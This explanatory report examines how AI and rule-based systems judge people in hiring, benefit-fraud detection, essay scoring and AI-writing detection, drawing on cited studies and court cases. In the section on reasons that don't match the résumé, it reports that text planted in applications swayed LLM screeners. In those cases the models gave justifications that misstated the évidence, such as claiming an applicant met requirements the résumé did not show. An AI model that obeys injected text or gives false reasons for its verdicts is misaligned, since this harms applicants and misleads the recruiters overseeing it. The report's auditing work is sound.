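Using a rubric, all four models reliably noticed preferred qualifications that the researchers had added, but they varied widely in detecting missing ones. When three required qualifications were missing, the detection rate ranged from 26% for MiniMax to 87% for DeepSeek. An employer that relies on a rubric should therefore test it on résumés with known gaps.

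For a human comparison, the study's experts made 186 judgments between baseline résumés and versions that differed by one qualification. They agreed with the intended order 80% of the time, even though the researchers had highlighted the edits. Some experts may have thought a particular edit unimportant. A model that occasionally disagrees with the intended order is not necessarily worse than a person.

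In side-by-side comparisons, all four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, by 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek. When the stronger résumé came first, those two models chose it less than half the time. In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best when it came last. But Vohra and Ravikiran found a small advantage for whoever came first, so employers can't apply a standard correction. They could run each comparison in both orders and treat contradictory answers as a tie, or have the model score each applicant separately.

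Names had little effect overall, although Nemotron's scores did differ significantly between some ethnic and gender groups.

### Reasons that don't match the résumé

Text in an application can sway a screener, and separating the applicant's evidence from the employer's instructions reduces this effect. Roy and colleagues also checked how attempts to influence the model affected its stated reasons. They examined 2,191 cases in which the model's ordinary verdict was the opposite of the one the interfering text or request was meant to produce.

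The interference changed the verdict in 93 cases, and in all 93 the reasons given had a new fault, such as a claim that the applicant met a requirement when the résumé had no evidence of it. The verdict stayed the same in the other 2,098 cases, and the reasons had a new fault in only eight of them. These figures support the claim in the paper's summary that decisions and justifications often diverge, but only for verdicts that someone had managed to manipulate.

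The count leaves out mistakes that a model had already made and then repeated, such as overlooking a missing qualification, which MiniMax often did with the rubric. A recruiter who wants to check a verdict therefore needs to compare the reasons with the résumé.

### When a model wrote the résumé

Many applicants now use a chatbot to write or polish their résumés, which could matter a lot if screeners prefer that style. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people wrote before generative AI became common and had several models produce their own versions. Each model then chose between its own version and the human one. After the researchers adjusted for content quality, the major models' preference for their own versions ranged from 67% to 82%, where 0% would mean no preference.

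In the study's simulations of hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

The models were less consistent in preferring their own writing to another model's. DeepSeek-V3 did, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did not. This suggests much of the disadvantage falls on people who write their own résumés, whichever chatbot their competitors use. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, cut the preference for AI-written résumés by 17% to 63%. The models tested are from the GPT-4o generation, and I would want the test repeated on current ones before relying on the exact figures.

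People respond to AI writing too, but they seem to adapt. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) studied applications for teaching posts in rural Ghana, about 60% of which contained at least one AI-written essay. Human graders at first gave the AI-written essays much higher marks than the others, but they became sceptical as they read more of them, and the gap halved. GPT-4, which graded the same essays, did not mark them down in this way. The graders' instructions did not mention AI use, so in a sense GPT-4 followed them more faithfully.

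AI writing can make applications more or less informative, depending on whom it helps. In the two field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026), it improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more interview invitations. The paper concludes that AI makes letters less informative to employers. But *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* found that, for some people from non-English-speaking countries, AI helped experts more than non-experts, which made the experts easier to identify.

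A résumé may be untrue, however well a screener reads it. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), an AI system interviewed applicants for a junior programming job. About 21% of those who completed the interview showed no proficiency in a required skill they had listed. An independent programmer who reviewed 60 of the transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's findings on whether applicants had shown a skill.

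### Field trials of AI interviewing

An interview collects new evidence, and several trials have followed what happened to applicants afterwards. In the largest, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a recruitment company that fills customer-service jobs in the Philippines randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a human or the AI, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

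With the AI interviewer, 9.73% of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70% with a human. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Both increases are larger than the 12% rise in offers, so the extra offers don't seem to have gone to people who soon left. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that new hires' productivity did not decline. The company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse.

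The trial is strong evidence that AI can conduct a structured interview, but it doesn't show that AI chooses better workers, because human recruiters made every hiring decision. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that the technology probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. He took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.

Aka and colleagues tested whether AI interviews help recruiters choose candidates, using 1,108 applicants who had completed one. When recruiters saw the AI's report, 46% of the finalists they picked passed a later human interview, compared with 29% when recruiters saw only résumés and an automatic résumé score. The human interviewer did not know which group a finalist came from. In a second trial, with the AI interview built into a live hiring process, the gap was 20 points, but each group had only 35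 finalists and the difference could be due to chance. Two of the paper's authors work for the company that sells the system, and passing an interview doesn't show that someone will do the job well.

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of human and AI screeners. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews for American technology jobs, and the researchers looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn a year later. The AI's scores predicted employment and seniority at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores. The recruiters let an applicant's first answer influence how they scored the rest, and they scored differently at different times of day. They also bunched their ratings together, whereas in essay marking the models did so.

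However, career outcomes on LinkedIn partly reflect what other employers like. If those employers favour confident speakers, a tool that rewards confidence will predict who gets hired, even in jobs where confidence makes no difference to the work.

These interviews also deter applicants. About 75% of the applicants whom Aka and colleagues invited to an AI interview did not complete it. Avery and colleagues found that requiring recorded answers reduced the share of applicants who continued by about 53%, and that many of the best qualified were among those who dropped out.

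The Ghanaian trial did let AI decide who advanced. Awuah and colleagues randomly assigned 697 applications to different forms of grading. GPT-4 working alone raised the share of applicants eventually hired by about 11 percentage points over human graders, a 73% relative increase. But GPT-4 gave higher grades on average, and anyone above a fixed cut score got an interview, so some of the gain may come from interviewing more people. The organisation could also have done that by lowering its cut score.

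### What outcome data would settle the question

To show that a screener selects better workers than recruiters do, an employer would have to give both the same number of jobs to fill from similar pools of applicants. It would then need to follow the hires long enough to judge their work by measures such as output, error rates, retention, and ratings from supervisors who don't know how each person was chosen. It should also count the applicants who drop out because of the screening method.

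The best way to compare the screener with the recruiters is to look at applicants they disagree on, since applicants both would hire don't show which is better. The employer could hire at random from the disputed group, which would also show the outcomes for some applicants who would normally be rejected.

Such a trial has to be large. Suppose 60% of the people only the recruiters would choose stayed in the job for at least a year, compared with 65% of those only the screener would choose. The employer would need about 1,500 hires in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the gap were ten points, it would need about 350 in each. Few employers hire that many people for one role, but the Philippine recruitment company made roughly 5,000 offers in its main comparison, so a large recruiter could probably run such a trial.

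## What happens when software flags people for fraud or cheating?

People can often find out later whether a fraud flag was correct, whereas employers rarely learn whether they rejected the right applicants. Courts, regulators and official inquiries have checked the flags from several large systems.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. A tool that catches 90% of fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims will flag 90 of the 100 fraudulent claims and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or 15%, are correct.

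In general, if p is the share of claims that are fraudulent, s the share of fraud that the tool catches, and f the share of honest claims that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are correct = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

With the same tool, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent rises to 36% if 3% of all claims are fraudulent, and it reaches half only when about 5% are. If fraud stays at 1% of claims, the agency would have to cut wrong flags from 5% of honest claims to 0.9% for half of its flags to be correct.

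The agency could truthfully say that this tool finds fraud 15 times as well as random checks, which would find it only 1% of the time. DWP makes the same kind of comparison when it says its advances model does about three times as well as random selection. Without the underlying fraud rate, we can't work out from this comparison how many of the people flagged were honest.

The effect on the 495 honest claimants depends on what the agency does next. If a caseworker checks each flag properly, the claimants may face only a short delay. If the agency treats each flag as a finding of fraud, they may have to repay money they were entitled to. The four public cases below include both approaches. Michigan and Australia used simple rules, the Dutch tax authority and the city of Amsterdam used machine learning, and none of them used a language model.

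### Michigan: no reply meant fraud

In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five claimants, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system ran on logic trees, chains of if-then rules that Michigan's unemployment agency had written.

When an employer's wage records did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper. The rules treated a missed deadline as proof that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even for people who said they had not meant to give false information. The program could not judge intent. After a finding, it demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount, and if the claimant didn't pay, it seized tax refunds and then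 wages.

Many people learned of the finding only after the 30-day deadline to appeal had passed. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. Almost a year later, an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not reply, and in May 2015 the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted she had deleted some of the agency's emails, but she was no longer claiming benefits and had little reason to read them.

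A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review each decision the system recommended, and to make clear on the form that a reply was required. The agency automated the decisions anyway and left out the warning. The firm had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) gives an error rate of 93%, but that number comes from a January 2017 newspaper report, published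 before the review was complete.

The agency also reversed 44% of the 22,589 findings in cases the computer had referred to an investigator. This rate is a poor baseline for how well investigators would have done independently, because the computer had selected the cases and staff could apply the same logic trees.

In most of the reversed cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said, people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. Other reversals came from averaging wages over a whole quarter, which made someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March appear to be working while claiming. Partway through the agency's review of the cases with staff involvement, its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of reversals to this averaging.

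The problem came to light mainly because claimants challenged the accusations and their lawyers discovered, Carr writes, that the state could offer no evidence for them. A federal lawsuit ended in a settlement that required the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency to suspend collection and review the automated findings. The agency also agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email, and to delay collection while an appeal is pending, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

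The review led to refunds of more than $20.8 million. A separate class action produced another $20 million for about 3,000 people. The group was small because the state's Supreme Court had limited it to people from whom the agency first took money on or after March 9, 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). By the time a court approved the settlement in January 2024, some claimants had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. Claimants who sued the agency's supervisors personally got nothing from them. A federal appeals court held that the claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law (Justia, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023).

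### Australia: averaging a year's income

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, made a similar averaging error on a larger scale. It used simple arithmetic, with no machine learning, to spread the income in a person's tax records evenly over the period those records covered and compare the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

A student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then stop work and claim benefits, correctly reporting no income. Averaging would assign her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Students were especially likely to have this problem because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, according to an Austaxpolicy article by someone who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry.

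The person then had to explain the difference. The scheme covered income as far back as 2010–11, so some people would have needed payslips that were at least five years old. If a person could not explain the difference, the government recorded a debt, which it could collect from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures do not give a false positive rate, because when the government later recalculated some of the debts without averaging people's income, some people turned out to owe at least as much as it had taken.

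From the start, in late 2014, the government's own lawyers warned that averaging might break the law, which required officials to use people's actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging. A tribunal later rejected averaged debts in many individual cases, but the scheme continued until November 2019, the same month claimants began a class action.

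That action first ended in a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, then released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new allegation that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement worth up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. It also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death.

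Many people will receive a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for those payments. The first individually assessed payments are expected in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Such access would probably have exposed Robodebt early, since anyone who knew the rule could have worked through an example like the student's.

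### The Netherlands: nationality as a risk factor

The Dutch tax authority's system was harder to check in this way. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) describes how the authority used a machine-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. Nationality was one of the factors, so two parents with the same income and childcare costs could receive different scores.

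The Dutch childcare benefits scandal became public in 2019. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Officials ordered parents to pay back thousands of euros, and the country's highest administrative court upheld rulings against them, according to DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

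The model scored applications, but officials accused the parents and demanded the money, so the figure of 35,000 is not a count of the model's errors. An internal investigation into a separate list of suspected fraudsters found that managers had told tax staff to use people's nationality and appearance to judge whether they were a fraud risk, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

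The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000 and resigned in early 2021. In November 2021 the data protection regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the tax authority's use of applicants' dual nationality, including in the risk system. According to Enforcement Tracker, the regulator found this information unnecessary even for fighting organised fraud. Pinsent Masons reports that the authority should have deleted the data in 2014 but still held it on 1.4 million people in 2018.

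### Amsterdam: testing for bias before launch

Amsterdam wanted to avoid another such scandal when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers in the city review every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit applicants at home. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the choice of whom to investigate, and to select fewer people more accurately.

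The city used 3,400 past investigations to train an explainable boosting machine, a type of machine-learning model that lets staff see how much each factor contributed to a score. The model used 15 factors, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses, but not gender, nationality, age or postcode. Applicants who scored above 0.56 would go to an investigator.

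Leaving out nationality did not prevent bias, because other factors can be correlated with it. To look for this, the city ran the model on 11 months of recent applications and had experts reinvestigate those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the results using figures that the city supplied. For the original model, it compares Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in four ways:

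| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the second suggests bias against Dutch ones. They can disagree because the groups differed in how many applications warranted investigation. The percentages imply that this share was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. If d is the share of flags that are wrong, and p now stands for the share of applications that warrant investigation, the earlier quantities are related as follows:

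f = s × p/(1 − p) × d/(1 − d)

When p differs between two groups, a model that makes mistakes cannot have the same s, d and f for both groups, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most. Amsterdam chose the third row of the table because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

On that measure, the original model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

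To correct the model, the city changed how much weight each past case had in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had warranted investigation and more to those who hadn't, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the statistical link between needing investigation and whatever distinguished non-Western applicants in the data.

In testing, the correction made wrong flags fall almost equally on Western and non-Western applicants, and the city's internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that the correction widened this gap. The city's own analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

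### What the live pilot showed

A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed the project throughout. It argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate of fraud, nearly two in three flags from the tool in the opening example would be wrong.

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

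The model probably flagged too many people because its cut score of 0.56 was too low. More than half of its training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of recipients. The city could have raised the cut score. The reversed bias is harder to explain, but it may be partly due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of all applicants, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men, a difference that could easily be random.

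The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but the responsible city official stopped the pilot in November 2023. The project had cost roughly €535,000. Applicants went back to caseworkers, who had shown a similar bias, so ending the pilot didn't make the process fair. Stopping it was still reasonable, since the model had shown no advantage that would justify the risk.

Amsterdam did limited damage compared with the other three cases. Its own tests found the problem within months, although the applicants flagged in the pilot did face real investigations. The public record is less satisfactory, because the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the pre-pilot claims that it treats most groups more equally and judges applications better than staff do.

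### Detectors of AI-written student work

Schools and universities face a similar problem when software flags an essay as AI-written. Using a chatbot for an essay is probably much more common than benefit fraud, so a larger share of flags may be correct. But the flags are harder to check. A benefits agency can ask for a payslip, whereas a school has a probability based on the writing itself, and an honest student may have no document that disproves the flag.

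Accuracy varies greatly between products. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, published in 2025, Jabarian and Imas found that the best commercial detector they tested, Pangram, flagged almost no human writing as AI-generated, while an open-source detector often made this mistake. A school therefore can't rely on a false positive rate measured for a different product.

Even a low error rate adds up over a degree. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and a student submits 30 of them, the chance of being wrongly flagged at least once is about 26%, assuming the errors are independent. They may not be, because a student whose ordinary style resembles a chatbot's could be flagged repeatedly.

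AI-writing detectors seem to have wrongly flagged people writing in a second language. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays from the TOEFL English test, all by non-native writers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, and all seven flagged the same 18. They were far more accurate on essays by American eighth-graders. The researchers think the detectors looked for predictable wording, which is also common among writers with a smaller vocabulary. When the team had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer. The test used detectors from early 2023, so the 61% figure is not a reliable estimate for current products. A school can reasonably ask a supplier for separate results on non-native writers.

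### Language models in benefits offices

Michigan's new case reader for food aid looks for discrepancies, as MiDAS did, but leaves the decisions to staff. MiDAS did most of its harm after it found a discrepancy, when it inferred fraud and collected the money. Michigan has since banned by law fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

A language model could avoid one of MiDAS's faults by reading a claimant's explanation instead of a multiple-choice answer. But it could misread the explanation, and a lawyer would have no logic tree to examine.

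Amsterdam has given up on using AI to evaluate welfare applicants, according to one of its policy advisers. It now has a tool that helps people get municipal tax relief. Since July 2025, the tool has selected applications that appear to qualify, and staff make the final decision, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's entry *Discharge advice tool*. The entry describes data analysis and does not mention a language model. A wrong selection costs the city some money but doesn't put an honest person under investigation.

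Dutch authorities disagree about whether to continue automated fraud selection. The data protection regulator has concluded that agencies need no special legislation for it if any consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention, according to a document in the government's Officiële Bekendmakingen (official publications). In May 2026 a state commission on discrimination urged the government to stop data-driven fraud profiling (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026). The regulator's position depends on caseworkers questioning the flags they receive, but people often accept a computer's recommendation without checking it closely.

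## Why do errors go unnoticed?

Michigan's false fraud findings came to light because the state demanded money from people, and some of them went to lawyers. Most wrong judgments give people less reason to object. A child whose essay gets a four instead of a six may never think about it again, and a rejected job applicant usually has nothing to compare the decision with.

### The Massachusetts essays

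In the summer of 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some scores on the state's English test did not fit the students' essays. The teacher told the principal and district leaders, and Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

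The state eventually said that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays had been scored wrongly, in 145 school districts, Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. The state blamed a temporary technical issue. Cognia, the contractor that runs the test, had the affected essays rescored.

Massachusetts had tested scoring engines like this one for years. According to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019), an engine that rescored close to 400,000 answers from the 2018 tests met the state's criteria on nearly all measures. A trial like that shows how well an engine predicts human scores when it is working properly, so it can't rule out a technical fault in a later year.

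The state's education department says it learned of the fault because it gives districts time each summer to report discrepancies in preliminary results. Boston.com places the teacher's discovery in mid-July, but Massachusetts DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) lists August 6 for the release of preliminary student results and August 6–11 for reporting discrepancies. Lowell may have seen some scores earlier. A district that relied on the published schedule had four working days in the middle of the summer holidays to report errors.

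### How many students, and how many human readers?

The department also said that the fault affected an average of one or two students' scores in each of the 145 districts. This conflicts with the other figures. The safer average is nearly ten essays per district, based on 1,400 essays in 145 districts. Students in grades 3 to 8 write one or two essays each, so even if every affected student had two wrong scores, the average would be almost five students per district. The department may have meant one or two students per school, or it may have been describing a typical district, with a few large districts having most of the errors.

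Accounts of how people check the scores also conflict. Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* says that in grades 3 to 8, the scoring engine gives the first score and people also score 10% of the essays. In grade 10, a person and the engine both score every essay.

The Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report*, which Cognia prepared, gives a different account of essay scoring in grades 3 to 8. Rhode Island uses the Massachusetts tests, and the contractor scores both states' answers in one pool. The report says that the engine's score was final for the 90% of essays on which it was most confident, and that only people scored the other 10%. According to a footnote, this design produced no pairs of human and machine scores.

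In both descriptions, people read about a tenth of the younger students' essays, but only the department's version checks the engine. If people rescored a random 10% of all the essays, as the department's page says, they would have read about 140 of the 1,400 that were wrongly scored. If they read only the essays on which the engine was least confident, as the technical report says, they would have missed any wrong score that it gave with high confidence. The technical report is probably the better guide to 2025, because it describes that year's scoring in detail and the footnote explains why a standard statistic is missing. The department's page may describe an earlier procedure.

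### Errors spread thinly

About one essay in 536 had a wrong score. If the errors fell at random, the chance that a school with 60 essays had at least one is:

1 − (1 − 1,400/750,000)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.11

About 89% of schools that size would have had nothing to find. A teacher with 25 essays would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing an error.

The statewide figures would not have revealed the fault either. Even if all 1,400 essays had lost six points, the average score would have fallen by only about 0.01 points.

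The errors may not have been random, though. If they were, a school with 60 essays would have three or more only about once in 5,000 cases, yet Crocker-Roberge found three scores that looked wrong. Either the fault affected some batches more than others, or one or two of those scores were ordinary disagreements. Bunched errors are easier to notice where they occur, but even more schools then see no sign of a problem.

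Scoring companies have a good way to catch careless human scorers. According to the Rhode Island report, supervisors secretly mixed in essays and answers with known scores, equal to 5% of each person's workload, and voided the work of anyone whose accuracy was unsatisfactory. The same method works on an automated scoring engine. If the Massachusetts fault occurred at random, planting 1,000 essays would have had about an 85% chance of producing at least one wrong score, though someone would still have had to investigate it rather than dismiss it as an oddity.

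### Scores that look reasonable

The fault was easy to spot because the essay obviously deserved more than a zero. A four would have been much harder to question, since competent people often disagree by a point. In the pool that Massachusetts shares with Rhode Island, two human scorers rating third- and fourth-graders' short reading answers from 0 to 3 gave the same score only 57% to 61% of the time. They differed by one point another 36% to 37% of the time.

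This ordinary disagreement can also hide errors from an official check. The human scorers differed by two points or more on 3% to 6% of the short answers. If people and the engine disagreed that often on a random sample of 75,000 essays, the sample would contain 2,400 to 4,400 such gaps, but only about 140 essays affected by the fault. A reviewer would quickly spot a six that had become a zero, but a four that had become a two would look like ordinary disagreement.

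Errors are harder to notice if a language model avoids the ends of the scale, as the models in the UK study did, because a mark of 62 for an essay that deserved 75 still looks plausible.

The 1,400 may therefore be an undercount. A Massachusetts parent argues in *An open letter about AI grading children's essays* (jimkang) that the state counted only errors that were obvious and discoverable. ClassCloud, an AI company with a newsletter for school districts, says Crocker-Roberge reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the engine took points off when students quoted the passage without quotation marks. If this second-hand account is accurate, the deductions look like a learned pattern, which rescoring the essays hit by a temporary fault would not have corrected.

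Complaints also give a skewed picture of errors. A student whose score is two points too high has no reason to report it, so a school that learns of errors only through complaints will hear almost entirely about scores that are too low.

### Good averages and wrong results

Suppose 10,000 students take a test, and a scoring engine gives 80% of them the right score, 10% one point too low and 10% one point too high. Its average error is zero, and every score is within one point of the right one.

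Suppose 600 students deserve exactly the pass mark and another 600 deserve one point less. The engine will fail 60 of the first group and pass 60 of the second. The pass rate stays the same, so neither the average nor the pass rate shows that 120 students have the wrong result.

Texas now looks for some of these errors. Since December 2025, people have rescored essays by students who are one point short of the next level, without waiting for a request, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. The rule helps students whom the engine scored too low, but it doesn't correct the scores of those who passed by mistake. Schools can also ask for rescoring, and *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that thousands of reading results have improved after people rescored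 the answers.

### The applicants an employer never sees again

Massachusetts could correct its scores because it still had the essays. An employer that wrongly rejects someone has no such evidence, because it never sees that person do the job.

An employer can't tell how well its screener works from the success rate of its hires alone, because that rate also depends on who applied. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, the employer hires the 200 whom the screener ranks highest, and 120 of them do well. If only 130 of the 1,000 applicants would have done well, the screener found nearly all of them. If 600 would have, choosing 200 applicants at random would have worked about as well. The employer sees the same 120 successful employees in both cases.

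An employer cannot solve this problem by collecting more data on the people it hires. If it retrains the screener on its employees' performance, the training data still include nothing about the kinds of people the old version rejected. LinkedIn records of later careers, which Avery and colleagues used, provide only some of the missing information.

Benefit agencies rarely investigate claims that a model rates as low-risk, so its mistakes on those claims can go unnoticed. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions checks for such mistakes by sending caseworkers some randomly chosen requests for benefit advances. An employer could do the same by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants whom the screener had rejected. This takes some interview time, but it's probably the easiest way to find out which good applicants the screener misses.

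### Why one employer cannot see a two-point gap

An employer can at least count how many applicants from each group it selects. Small gaps are still very hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of applicants it needs in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

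The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. If the screener selects 50% of one group and 48% of the other, n is about 7.85 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or 9,800 applicants per group. Detecting a gap between 50% and 40% would take only about 385 per group. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of applicants needed.

An employer with 500 applicants in each group would have only about a one in ten chance of detecting the two-point gap, and it would easily pass the four-fifths rule. But if 100 such employers used the same screener, together they would reject about 1,000 people who would have been selected at the other group's rate.

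The supplier could detect the gap more easily, because pooling the records of 20 of these employers would give it 10,000 applicants per group. Even then, the gap could reflect a difference in qualifications.

A paired-résumé audit deals with both problems. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5 gave the two résumés different answers in about 6% of pairs. At that rate, about 1,100 pairs with identical qualifications would be enough to detect a two-point gap. An employer can run that many in an afternoon, so it has little excuse for not checking, even if bias is hard to see in its own hiring records.

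### A second model that agrees with the first

Using a second model to check the first one's work fails when both make the same mistakes, as the three models in the UK marking study often did.

Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, found a similar overlap outside grading. They had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, gender identities and political views in everyday situations, and collected cases in which its behaviour differed by group. When they ran 306 of these cases on two other models, the groups' choices fell in a similar order 92.8% of the time with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 94.1% with Qwen3.8-Max. An organisation that used one of these models to check another would mostly find that the two agreed.

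The overlap may be smaller in ordinary use. All three models received the same scenarios and written descriptions of the people they were playing, so some of the agreement could come from those descriptions. Two models can also differ sharply, especially when one is much smaller than the other.

### People who do not know they were scored

The open letter's writer learned from a news report that software was grading the state's essays. The department had already announced the change in an update on the tests and described it on its website. Few parents are likely to read either, and a parent who assumes that a trained person read the essay has less reason to question a strange score.

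Mistakes made without AI can stay hidden in the same way. Boston's school district miscalculated the grade averages of 152 applicants to its three selective exam schools over two years. Most were students from outside the district whose schools used letter grades. The district learned of the error when one student's tutor called, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS: ‘Error’ blocked exam school admissions for dozens*. The tutor in Boston and the teacher in Lowell both knew enough about a student's work to doubt an official number. A job applicant rarely has anyone in that position, because nobody outside the company sees the score.

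### Judgments that nobody counts as judgments

Grading, hiring and fraud detection are easy to recognise as decisions about people. An agent that manages someone's inbox also makes decisions about people when it chooses which messages to answer first, but few organisations would think to audit it for bias.

*Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) tested five models in the role of a professor who receives emailed requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV. When the models received one request at a time, they approved every one, whatever country the requester came from, so an audit that used only this test would have found no bias.

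The researchers then made the models choose between two requesters, one from the richer countries of the Global North and one from the Global South. They used 2,560 pairs of countries and presented each pair in both orders. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the requester from the South between 75% and 87% of the time. Two small open-weight models usually chose the requester from the North. Llama 3.1 8B chose the South 30% of the time, and Gemma 3n chose it 15% of the time.

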